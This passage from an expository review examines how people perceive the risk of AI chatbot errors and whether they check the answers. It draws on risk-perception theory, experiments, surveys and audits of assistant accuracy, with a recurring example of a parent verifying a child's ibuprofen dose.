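Most of these are the parent's own estimates of the quantities in the checking rule. The theory splits the chance that a check catches an error into the chance that the check works when done correctly and the chance that the parent does it correctly. If a careful reader of the leaflet would spot 90% of wrong doses, but the parent expects to read it correctly only half the time, the parent's overall estimate is 45%. A leaflet that let careful readers spot more wrong doses would not help this parent much, but a simpler one might.

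Perceived vulnerability is a person's sense of their own risk. A parent may believe that chatbots often make mistakes, yet think that their own question is too easy for a chatbot to get wrong, or that an attentive parent would catch any mistake. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which most people considered themselves better than average drivers and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may not change such beliefs about one's own risk.

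The pleasure of smoking, a reward, is easy to distinguish from withdrawal, a cost of quitting. But much of the reward for not checking an AI output is the time saved, which is also a cost of checking, so a researcher who asks about both may count the same time twice.

Rogers's 1975 version multiplied severity, vulnerability and response efficacy together, much as the checking rule does, so a person who put any of them at zero would have no motivation to take the precaution. The 1983 version no longer requires multiplication, so a strong sense of threat might motivate even someone who doubts that the precaution works. A later theory, the extended parallel process model, predicts instead that people who feel threatened but see no workable precaution will try to control their fear rather than the danger, for example by denying that the danger exists.

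These theories suit hazards with one recommended precaution, such as quitting smoking. A chatbot user can take at least two precautions against an answer that seems dangerous, checking it or ignoring it. Someone who feels a strong threat but has no good way to check answers may therefore rely on AI less without checking anything.

How a precaution is described also affects people's willingness to take it. Slovic and colleagues told one group of students about a disease that would strike 20% of the population and a vaccine that protected half of those who took it. They told another group about two strains that would each strike 10%, and a vaccine that fully protected against one strain but not the other. Both vaccines cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the second group said they would get vaccinated, against 40% of the first. If this carries over to AI, a check that rules out one kind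 of error may appeal more than an equally useful check that catches half of all errors.

### When experiments raise perceived risk

Only an experiment can show that worry causes people to take more precautions, because surveys show only that the two go together. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, combined the results of experiments that had successfully raised people's appraisal of a risk and then measured their intentions or behavior. They counted four things as risk appraisal: the perceived likelihood of harm, its severity as people perceived it, emotions people feel now about the risk, such as fear, and emotions they expect to feel later, such as regret.

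The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Raising risk appraisal strengthened intentions (*d* = 0.31 across 217 tests) and changed behavior (*d* = 0.23 across 93 tests). Suppose 30% of people would check an AI answer anyway, and the tendency to check follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.23 would then raise the share who check to about 38%, still a minority.

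Raising perceived likelihood had a larger effect when people also became more afraid or came to see the harm as more severe. The effect was also larger when experiments strengthened people's belief that the precaution works and that they could carry it out, or made the precaution less burdensome. The largest effects came from raising risk appraisal and both kinds of efficacy belief at once (*d* = 0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behavior). In the example, a *d* of 0.45 would bring the share who check to about 47%.

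This supports Rogers's view that threat and coping matter together. But the 0.45 does not isolate the effect of perceived risk under good conditions, because people who learn that a precaution is effective and easy may change their behavior without becoming more afraid. Even in these experiments, the effect on behavior was less than half the effect on intentions, so studies that only ask people whether they *would* check an AI answer should be interpreted cautiously.

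Sheeran and colleagues left out experiments that failed to raise risk appraisal, which was sensible because they were studying what happens when people come to see more risk. Their results don't show what will happen if a company or a health agency issues a warning, since people may not see more risk after reading it. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) examined the effect of issuing warnings in the case of vaccination. It found 18 randomized trials of messages about disease risk and could combine 16 of them.

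The messages raised risk appraisal by only 0.16. They made people feel slightly more susceptible to the disease but did not make it seem more severe. The estimated effects were 0.14 on the intention to get vaccinated and 0.04 on actual vaccination, and neither differed reliably from zero. By contrast, Sheeran and colleagues had found an effect of 0.33 on vaccination behavior in experiments that raised risk appraisal. So the messages may have had little effect on vaccination because they raised risk appraisal so little. The trials don't prove that warnings are useless, because few of them measured vaccination itself and few tried to raise efficacy beliefs.

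### Money at stake

Attaching money to an error is another way to make it matter more. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias?*, tested whether this makes people less likely to believe false statements. In their first experiment, 72 volunteers in Belgium listened to two reports of robberies. They knew that one speaker in each report, identifiable by gender, gave only false information. The false statements made one robber look worse and the other look better. The true parts described similarly serious crimes, so a listener who ignored the false statements should have judged the two robbers about equally.

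Participants without a bonus judged the robber whom false information had made look worse more harshly, by an average of 0.74 points across four scales, one of which was a prison term of up to ten years. Participants who had been promised 5 euros per report for proposing a fair sentence showed almost no difference (−0.02). This is striking because Pantazi and colleagues had earlier found that neither holding people accountable nor years of experience as a judge removed the bias.

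The second experiment, with 284 people online, varied when participants learned about the bonus. The false statements shifted judgments by 1.14 points in the group without a bonus, by 0.47 in the group that heard about it before the reports, and by 1.25 in the group that heard about it only afterwards. Learning about the bonus afterwards therefore did not reduce the shift. That group also remembered 30% of the false statements as true, the same share as the group without a bonus. High stakes apparently made people listen more carefully but did not help them correct what they had already taken in. A chatbot user who realizes only after reading an answer that a lot depends on it might have the same difficulty.

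However, these participants knew which statements were false and only had to keep track of them. A chatbot's errors aren't labelled, so the user has to find them. Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii (2026) studied this harder task in *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication*. They asked 1,843 people to judge whether health-related statements were true, allowed them to look for evidence elsewhere, and offered some of them money for accuracy. The money increased neither their effort in checking nor their accuracy.

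Participants who checked more did judge more accurately, though media professionals gained more from checking than laypeople did. One possible reason the money failed, based on Protection Motivation Theory, is that it raised the stakes without making checking easier or teaching people how to do it. It may also have been too little to make the effort worthwhile. In both studies, the money changed what people could gain by being right, which differs from making them think a statement is probably wrong.

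### Why a survey can point the wrong way

Many studies ask people how much risk they see and what precautions they take, then compute the correlation. Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004) explain in *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior* that this can mislead because it mixes up two causal claims. The behavior motivation hypothesis is that people who feel at risk go on to take precautions, which produces a positive correlation between perceived risk and precaution. The risk reappraisal hypothesis is that people who have taken a precaution then feel less at risk, which produces a negative correlation. A survey taken at a single moment shows only the net correlation after the two effects have partly canceled out.

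Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues could separate the effect of perceived risk on vaccination from the effect of vaccination on perceived risk because a Lyme disease vaccine had just come onto the American market. In spring 1999 they interviewed unvaccinated homeowners in three counties with high rates of the disease, and in fall 2000 they interviewed 745 of them again. By then, 10% of those who had at first thought they were likely to catch the disease had been vaccinated, compared with 2% of those who had thought it unlikely. At the second interview, 22% of the vaccinated still thought they were likely to catch it, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated. The second interview alone would have suggested that feeling at risk puts people off vaccination.

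The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that 100 people start using a chatbot, and half of them think it poses a high risk to them. Of these 50, 30 begin to check its answers, while only 5 of the other 50 do. Later, 20 of the 30 decide that they are fairly safe because they check. Nobody else changes their mind.

| | Of those who see high risk | Of those who see low risk |
|---|---|---|
| By risk seen at the start, share who check | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
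| By risk seen later, share who check | 10 of 30 (33%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Perceived risk made people six times as likely to check, yet a survey taken later would find practically no relationship.

Better questions reduce the problem. The question "How likely is it that a wrong answer will harm you?" is ambiguous because some people will take their own checking into account and others won't. Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues recommend stating the behavior in the question, which here would mean asking how likely harm would be if the person used the answers without checking them. Of the 18 vaccination trials Parsons and colleagues reviewed, 14 did not ask about risk this way. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*, argue that poor measurement and analysis have often made the link between perceived risk and behavior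 look weak.

Following people over time also leaves some questions open. Only 46 people in the Lyme study got the vaccine, and something else, such as a doctor's advice, might have both worried them and led them to get it. Checking an AI also differs from vaccination because each check gives people some information about how often the AI is wrong, whereas people learn nothing about how common a disease is from getting vaccinated. If several checks in a row find no errors, people may become convinced that the AI is safe even without checking, and may then stop.

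### Learning the odds from experience

People who use a chatbot every day can form an impression of its reliability from experience, without seeing a statistic. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. In one of its six problems, which resembles deciding whether to spend time checking an output, participants could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing two buttons and watching the outcomes for as long as they liked.

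Hertwig and colleagues describe the second group as underweighting the rare event, choosing as if it were less likely than it was. This seems to conflict with the finding that people overestimate rare causes of death, such as tornadoes and botulism. But people mostly hear about these from the news, whereas when they face a rare danger themselves, usually nothing happens.

Small samples are part of the explanation. The typical participant looked at only 15 outcomes in total for both buttons, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true probability would imply. For an AI that gives a wrong answer a fraction *p* of the time, with errors independent of one another, the chance of seeing no error in *n* uses is

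$$(1-p)^n$$

If an AI has an error rate of 1%, about 60% of users will have seen no errors after 50 uses (0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605). Another 31% will have seen one error, which suggests a rate of 2%, and 9% will have seen two or more. The average error rate across all users matches the true rate, but most users have seen an AI that looks safer than it is, and a minority have seen one that looks much worse.

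A perfect record over 50 uses is weak evidence of safety. Even if the error rate were 5.8%, one user in 20 would see no errors in 50 uses. This calculation assumes that users notice every error. If the error rate is 1% and users notice only half the errors, they will see an error in 0.5% of uses, and about 78% of them will see none in 50 uses. People who never check are likely to notice the fewest errors, so their experience gives them the least reason to start checking.

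Researchers disagree about whether unlucky samples are the whole explanation. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that they largely are, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If people merely lack information, publishing an AI's error rate should correct them, but it may not if they give rare events too little weight even when they know the odds.

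Experience also matters when people can see every outcome. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) gave 48 participants 100 chances to check something with one click. Skipping the check earned 2 points nine times in ten and lost 11 points otherwise. Checking used up 1 point but canceled the large loss, so it earned more on average (0.8 points against 0.7). After each choice, participants saw how many points both options would have earned. On the first trial 71% checked, but by the third only 23% did, and the average over all 100 trials was 41%.

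In another version, checking earned 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, which made it a bad policy. People still checked 64% of the time, so they were not simply lazy. In both versions they favored whatever had usually worked. Roth and colleagues could predict this well with a model in which people recall one to nine past trials at random and choose what did best in them. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, even someone who recalls nine past uses at random would recall no error about 91% of the time, however long they have used it.

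This suggests that making checks cheaper may do less than the checking rule implies. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues cut the cost of a check to a fifth, but checking rose only from 18% to 27%. A small bonus with the same average value, which made checking the best choice in 75% of trials instead of none, raised it to 60%. Slovic and colleagues similarly found that people preferred to insure against likely small losses rather than rare large ones, apparently because they thought of insurance as an investment that should pay out occasionally. By that standard, a check that finds an error only once in 100 times is a poor investment, even if catching that error justifies all 100 checks.

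The timing of a warning may matter too. In Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, participants chose 100 times between a button that paid a sure 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing them 15 dollars. Some received a warning about this risk before they started and others after 50 choices. In one version, everyone saw the outcomes of both buttons throughout, so by the second half the two groups had the same information. Yet those with the late warning chose the risky button 80% of the time, against 53% for those with the early one. This analysis left out the few participants who saw the loss occur. Another version delayed any loss until the end so that everyone could be included, and it found a similar gap of 71% to 46%.

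The risky button paid slightly more on average, so choosing it was not a mistake. But the same warning had less effect on people who were used to choosing it without a bad outcome. Barron and colleagues cite a similar pattern with the stomach drug cisapride. After regulators added a serious warning to its label, use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. Not all later experiments with warning labels have found that earlier experience weakens their effect, so this may depend on the situation.

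One possible remedy is to describe the risk over a longer period. Slovic and colleagues calculated that over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident is 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33%. People who considered these lifetime figures were more favorable to seat belts than people who thought about a single trip, and later studies suggested that similar broadcast messages could increase seat belt use. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 50.

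That figure may get people's attention, but it does not by itself make checking worthwhile, because the effort of checking adds up too. At a 1% error rate, each call to the pharmacist would still take more effort than it was worth to the parent.

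## Surveys of how risky people think AI is, set against measured error rates

Under the assumptions in the parent's example, someone should call the pharmacist if they put the chance of a wrong dose at 5%, but not if they put it at 1%. In the main psychometric surveys of AI, people rate its possible effects on their lives and on society, such as surveillance and unemployment, rather than the chance that an answer is wrong, so these surveys may not predict well who checks.

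### Rating 71 possible futures

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have run several surveys with the same 71 statements, all of which begin "In 10 years, AI". Some are plausible ("carries out medical diagnoses") and others speculative ("considers humans as a threat"). Each participant rates a random 15 on six-point scales for how likely each is, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall, which the researchers call its value. They convert the ratings to a range from −100 to +100. The approach comes from Slovic but omits the scales for dread, control, novelty and so on. It therefore measures how risky each prospect seems, but not where it falls on the dimensions of dread and unknown risk.

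*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population. The average statement scored 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value. Respondents rated misuse of AI by criminals as the greatest risk (68.4), followed by AI supervising people's private lives (67.1) and determining warfare (66.4). They rated a humorous AI as the least risky (−22.5). The averages depend on how many grim statements the researchers included, so the differences between statements are more informative than the overall level.

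Across the 71 statements, the weight of risk in overall value was −0.490 and the weight of benefit was 0.672. If two statements were rated equally useful but one was rated 10 points riskier, its overall value was about 5 points lower. Statements rated riskier were also rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.524, as the affect heuristic predicts.

Risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variance in value, which is suspiciously high. Part of the reason is that each statement's ratings were averaged over about 230 people. The scales may also overlap, as dread and perceived risk can. Someone who hates the idea of AI judges may rate them as risky, useless and negative.

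### Experts, and a comparison with China

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the same German sample with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also from Germany. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 German participants with 60 Chinese participants, recruited through personal contacts.

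| Group | Average risk | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Correlation of risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public (1,100) | 34.7 | −0.361 | 0.703 | −0.639 |
| AI experts (119) | 19.3 | −0.195 | 0.623 | −0.295 |
| Germans, personal contacts (52) | 18.4 | −0.337 | 0.715 | −0.342 |
| Chinese, personal contacts (60) | 3.5 | −0.463 | 0.484 | −0.496 |

The correlations in the table and the weights for the public and the experts are based on differences between people, which is why the public's figures differ from those above. The weights for the two small samples are based on differences between statements.

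Experts generally saw less risk in AI than the public did, and perceived risk had less influence on their overall judgment of it. Members of the public who thought AI very risky usually also thought it useless, while experts were more willing to call it both risky and useful. Experts rated the risk of self-driving cars at −11.1, against 36.1 among the public, but they saw more risk than the public did in an AI that "knows everything about me" (74.4 against 60.8). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the figures for single statements are rough.

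Expertise may not fully explain the gap. The experts were typically about 14 years younger than the public sample, and older members of the public saw more risk. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that age could account for about two fifths of the difference in average perceived risk. Although 78% of the experts were men, sex probably matters less, because men and women in the public sample saw about the same amount of risk.

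The gap also doesn't show that the public is mistaken. In Slovic's comparison, researchers could compare both groups' ratings with annual deaths, but no death count exists for "AI is more intelligent than humans". Experts can also sound alarmed when asked a different question. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, by 2030. They predicted that the most severe risks would come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization.

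The comparison with China is much weaker evidence. The Chinese participants weighed risk and benefit about equally, while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk. But only about a dozen people from each country rated each statement, and some results look like noise. The 52 Germans gave their highest risk rating, 83.3, to the prospect that AI "increases social justice", which scored 28.3 in the survey of 1,100 Germans. The two German samples also differed by 16 points in average risk, slightly more than the 15 points between the German and Chinese participants. The differences between countries may therefore depend as much on who happened to answer as on where they came from.

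### Where a wrong answer might fall

Researchers in Trieste measured dread and unknown risk by asking 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*). Generative AI, which produces text and images, was the only hazard that scored high on both. Malware, phishing and identity theft aroused dread but seemed well understood.

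Yet the same workers rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven. This is surprising because people who dread a hazard more usually rate it riskier, as these workers did within each hazard. The wording may explain the result. Identity theft is a harm by definition, whereas Carbone and colleagues described generative AI as a technology that creates content, with ChatGPT as an example. A worker could find the technology unsettling and still see little risk in using it.

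These workers rated generative AI in general, and none of Brauner's 71 statements is about AI giving wrong answers, so we can only infer where wrong answers fall on Slovic's dimensions. In the table below, the risk ratings come from Brauner and colleagues, and the last two columns are inferences from what Slovic's scales cover.

| In 10 years, AI ... | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Dread (inferred) | Unknown risk (inferred) |
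|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 67.1 | 64.7 | High: people don't choose it and can hardly avoid it | Medium: a familiar idea, but hard to notice |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | 43.9 | Very high: uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic | High: new, and experts disagree about it |
| destroys many jobs | 48.7 | 46.4 | Fairly high: involuntary and affects many at once, though not fatal | Fairly low: people know what unemployment is |
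| gives a wrong answer | Not asked | Not asked | Low: people choose to ask, can check, and usually suffer one at a time | Mixed: a familiar failing, but often invisible when it happens |

If this is right, wrong answers resemble the undramatic causes of death that people underestimated in the 1970s. Wrong answers harm people one at a time, and most cause no serious harm.

The placement must also depend on the task. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 Swiss adults to rate from 0 to 100 how high the risk would be if errors occurred in each of 17 tasks. Composing a song scored 25, searching for information 40, selecting a medical treatment 71 and making a medical diagnosis 72. Because the question assumes an error, the answers mostly reflect its severity, which corresponds to *L* in the checking rule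 rather than *p*. The parent's question about ibuprofen is both a search for information and the choice of a treatment, so a parent who thinks of it as looking something up may feel that much less is at stake.

Participants also said how much of each task AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). They wanted AI to do more of the work in searching for information (67) than in selecting a treatment (31). But across all 17 tasks, the correlation between the risk of an error and the preferred share for AI was only about −0.3. People see little risk in a bad song or novel but still want humans to write songs and novels. When Michel and Siegrist controlled for how objective each task seemed, the standardized coefficient for risk was −0.7, though an estimate from 17 tasks is imprecise.

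### General worry and doubt about one answer

Someone can be very worried about AI and have no particular reason to doubt the ibuprofen dose it gives them. Using AI for surveillance, war and crime is dangerous partly because it might do those jobs well, so a person who fears a highly capable AI might even trust its answers more. *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention* therefore separates worry about false or misleading AI content from worry about privacy, and notes that research has lacked a clear definition of the first.

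People can also worry about a general trend without worrying much about themselves. In the survey of 1,100 Germans, participants rated the risk that AI "destroys many jobs" at 48.7, but the risk that it "threatens my professional future" at only 15.1, although they were supposed to rate the risk to themselves in both cases. Some were retired, which may explain part of the difference. People may likewise feel less vulnerable to chatbot errors than their general worry would suggest.

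*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which 70% of 1,503 respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But "sometimes" could mean 1% of answers or 30%, so nobody can tell whether these respondents were right about the error rate. Two people who gave the same answer might also differ in whether they would check a given output.

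Questions about people's own experience have a similar problem. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents reported coming across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The error rate this implies depends on how much people use chatbots. If everyone asked 50 questions a month, noticing errors in 3.3% of answers would be enough for 81% of them to notice at least one. If everyone asked only 10, they would have to notice errors in 15% of answers. Users miss some errors, which would make the true error rate higher in both cases, though they may also mistake some correct answers for wrong ones.

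### What audits measure

The measured error rate of AI assistants depends on what auditors count as an error. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news that spring. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, but the most common problem was poor sourcing, and only 20% of answers had major problems of accuracy. A reader who takes 45% as the share of false answers will overestimate the risk of being misinformed by these assistants.

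Medical audits often concentrate on difficult or dangerous cases. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the test emergencies. That rate is alarming for anyone having an emergency, but it is not the error rate for health questions in general. If one question in 20 concerned an emergency, this kind of mistake would affect 2.6% of questions.

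The editorial also reports another study, in which major models hallucinated in 50% to 83% of cases when researchers deliberately put invented details into the prompts. The result shows how easily a false premise can mislead a model, which matters if patients misremember a diagnosis or the name of a test, but it doesn't show that half of ordinary answers contain hallucinations.

All of these tests predate the models released in the second half of 2026, which may well do better. A user who remembers an alarming figure from an old audit could therefore overestimate the current risk.

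### Estimates of accuracy against tested accuracy

A fairer test of perceived risk is to show people particular answers, ask how likely each is to be right, and compare their estimates with the truth. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) did this with answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions from several language models, now old ones. Participants also read the models' explanations. The study measured how far confidence departed from accuracy with the expected calibration error:

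$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

To compute it, researchers sort the *N* judgments into groups with similar confidence. Group *b* contains *n*<sub>b</sub> judgments with an average confidence of *c*<sub>b</sub>, and the model was right for a fraction *a*<sub>b</sub> of them. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 80 answers, of which 75% are right, and 60% confident in another 20, of which 50% are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14, so the reader's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average.

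The study computed this error for both the participants and the models' own confidence in their answers. The participants' error was much larger, on multiple-choice questions mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations evidently did not help people recognize which answers had lower model confidence.

This is consistent with the finding that most people know AI makes mistakes. A person can believe that chatbots are often wrong and still be convinced by a particular answer, because it comes with a fluent explanation. The parent may think that "AI makes things up" and still see nothing wrong with 15 ml.

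A reader can also be well calibrated without being able to tell which answers are wrong. In the example above, the chatbot got 70 of the 100 answers right. A second reader who gave every answer a 70% chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero, but would have no idea which 30 to reject. Teaching people the average error rate could therefore remove their overconfidence and help them decide how often to check, without helping them identify the wrong answers.

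People try to judge which questions a chatbot is likely to get wrong, though perhaps not very well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot tended to disagree with its answer even when it was correct, and so ended up wrong themselves. The effect was large, and the study interprets it as underreliance. This result alone does not prove that their sense of difficulty was useless, because anyone who doubts more will reject more right answers, and they may also have rejected enough wrong ones to make up for it.

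Together, these two studies suggest that people can misjudge AI error in both directions. They may trust a fluent answer too much and reject a correct one because the question seems hard for a machine.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is isn't a reliable way to judge the risk of error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested models across a range of tasks and found that their confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average, so a user who adopted a model's confidence would underestimate the risk. Even so, models may be better calibrated than the people who read their answers.

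### The user and the model together

So far, the measured risk has been the chance that the model is wrong. But people care whether they end up with the right answer, which also depends on what they tell the model and how they interpret its reply. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* summarizes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which chatbots identified the condition with 95% accuracy when given medical scenarios directly. When members of the public used chatbots for the same scenarios, they identified the condition in only 35% of cases, raising the error rate from 5% to 65%.

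A pair can fail at several points. Let *r* be the chance that the chatbot names the right condition during the conversation, *u* the chance that the user then accepts it, and *g* the chance that the user finds the right condition when the chatbot hasn't named it. The pair succeeds with probability

$$r u + (1-r) g$$

With made-up figures of *r* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.125, the result is 0.35, as in the trial. Suppose the chatbot did as well in conversation as it did alone, so that *r* rose to 0.95. The pair would still succeed only 48% of the time, because users would still reject or overlook half of the right suggestions. If *u* were the main problem, clearer replies would help more than a more accurate model. We can't tell from the 35% figure alone whether *r* or *u* is the main problem, and newer chatbots may narrow the gap by asking better questions.

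So a person can know the model's error rate exactly and still greatly underestimate their own risk. Someone who reads that a chatbot diagnoses 95% of cases correctly may conclude that they have a 5% chance of being misled. In this trial, people's chance of ending up without the right condition was 13 times as high. The *p* in the checking rule should therefore be the chance that the user is about to act on a wrong conclusion, whether the mistake came from the model or the user.

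What a check covers also matters. Some ibuprofen syrups contain 200 mg per 5 ml rather than 100 mg. If the parent asks about the weaker syrup but has the stronger one at home, the correct answer of 15 ml would give the child twice the intended dose. A second chatbot asked the same question would confirm the 15 ml, but reading the label on the bottle could reveal the mistake.

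## Surveys that relate perceived risk to reported checking

Several recent surveys measure both how risky people think mistakes in AI outputs are and whether they check those outputs. People who see more risk generally report more checking, or at least a stronger intention to check. The correlations are moderate and could partly come from the way people fill in questionnaires.

### Six beliefs and the intention to check

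Du (2026), in *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, surveyed 432 students in China who had used AI for learning. The questionnaire follows Protection Motivation Theory. Students used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate three statements about each of the theory's six beliefs, three about their motivation to protect themselves from unverified AI content, and three about their intention to verify it.

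The analysis assumes that the six beliefs affect motivation, which in turn affects intention. Each belief's path coefficient is the expected difference in motivation, in standard deviations, between two students who differ by one standard deviation in that belief and hold the other five equally strongly. The coefficient from motivation to intention was 0.52, so multiplying a belief's coefficient by 0.52 gives its implied effect on intention.

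| Belief | Average answer | Path to motivation | Implied effect on intention | Simple correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived severity | 3.56 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.48 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Rewards of not checking | 3.82 | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Response efficacy | 3.71 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Self-efficacy | 3.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Response cost | 3.69 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.31 |

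All six coefficients have the sign the theory predicts, but each belief's effect is small. A student one standard deviation higher on perceived severity would score less than 0.1 points higher on intention. The two efficacy beliefs have slightly larger coefficients than the two risk beliefs, but with standard errors of 0.06, the differences could easily be due to chance. The students agreed most strongly that skipping the check is convenient. Their average intention to verify was 3.21, just above the middle of the scale.

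The simple correlations are larger partly because the beliefs are correlated with each other. For example, students who thought errors were serious also tended to think that checking works. But if severity affected intention only through motivation, severity and intention would correlate at about 0.26, the product of motivation's correlations with severity (0.48) and intention (0.54). The actual correlation was 0.39, and those for the other five beliefs were also higher than this calculation predicts. Either the beliefs also affect intention directly, or something else influences both answers, such as a wish to look like a careful student. The 0.52 may also be too high, because one of the motivation statements is about using AI content cautiously, which is close to intending to check it.

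Du also looked for combinations of beliefs that accompany a high intention to verify. The method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, gives each student a score between 0 and 1 for how fully they belong to a group, such as students who see high severity. The median student scores 0.5, so "high" means high for this sample. A student's score for a combination is the lowest of their scores for its parts. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is student *i*'s score for a combination and *y*<sub>i</sub> is their score for high intention, then

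$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i x_i}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

Consistency is near 1 if students who fit the combination nearly always have a high intention. Coverage measures how much of the high intention in the sample the combination accounts for. Three combinations emerged:

| | Combination 1 | Combination 2 | Combination 3 |
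|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived severity | High | High | Any |
| Perceived vulnerability | High | Any | High |
| Rewards of not checking | Low | Low | Any |
| Response efficacy | High | High | High |
| Self-efficacy | High | Any | High |
| Response cost | Low | Any | Low |
| Protection motivation | High | High | High |
| Consistency | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Coverage | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Each combination pairs at least one belief about risk with the belief that checking works, and with either a low burden of checking or a low reward for skipping it. That fits the theory, but the consistency figures are much weaker evidence than they look. A student's score on a combination is their lowest score on any of its conditions, so most students score low on a long combination, and a low score rarely exceeds their score for intention. If all the scores were independent and spread evenly between 0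 and 1, the expected consistency of a combination of *k* conditions would be (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which is 0.89 for the seven conditions in the first combination, 0.83 for the four in the second and 0.86 for the five in the third. These beliefs are correlated, which lowers the expected consistency to very roughly 0.8. The combinations therefore add little to the evidence from the path coefficients.

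### Worried users who keep using AI

Other surveys also find that perceived risk and checking are correlated. In *What Drives the Rise in Risk Perception*, Liu (2026) found a correlation of 0.46 between perceived risk and willingness to check facts among 141 AI users. The study was small and measured willingness with only two questions, but the figure is not far from the correlations among the Chinese students.

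Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI risks and resilience*, surveyed 789 users and distinguished the perceived risk of hallucination from concerns about privacy. Both were associated with less favorable attitudes to generative AI. Users who saw a higher risk of hallucination reported more verification, while those more concerned about privacy took steps to protect their data. People thus seem to choose precautions that suit the risk they see.

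People who perceive a risk may still keep using AI. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that the link between users' attitudes and their intention to keep using AI depended on how much they verified. They suggest that perceived risk need not deter people who take precautions. In *Bridging risk and retention*, Shin, Rasul and Shahzad (2026) found that users often respond to perceived risk by verifying information and managing their privacy, and then keep using AI.

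Surveys of users leave out people who stopped using AI because they thought it too risky. Suppose 100 users come to see hallucinations as a serious danger, and 40 quit, 40 start checking and 20 change nothing. If the remaining 60 were surveyed, two thirds would report checking, although only 40% of the original 100 started to. The survey would also miss the 40 people whose reliance on AI fell the most.

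### Mental effort and confidence

The effort of understanding an answer may matter as much as the perceived risk. Alhur and Alnasser (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice*, surveyed 487 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used generative AI for health purposes. Respondents who reported a higher cognitive load (the mental effort of processing information) had a weaker intention to verify the advice (−0.27) and a stronger intention to follow it without verifying (0.29).

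This is worrying, because someone who struggles to understand an answer will also find it harder to notice an error in it. The checking rule helps explain the result, since a confusing answer takes more effort to check and the check is less likely to succeed. People who were more confident in using technology had a stronger intention to verify (0.25), and the link between load and verification was weaker among them. For people one standard deviation above average in confidence, the coefficient for load works out at about −0.17, compared with −0.37 for people one standard deviation below.

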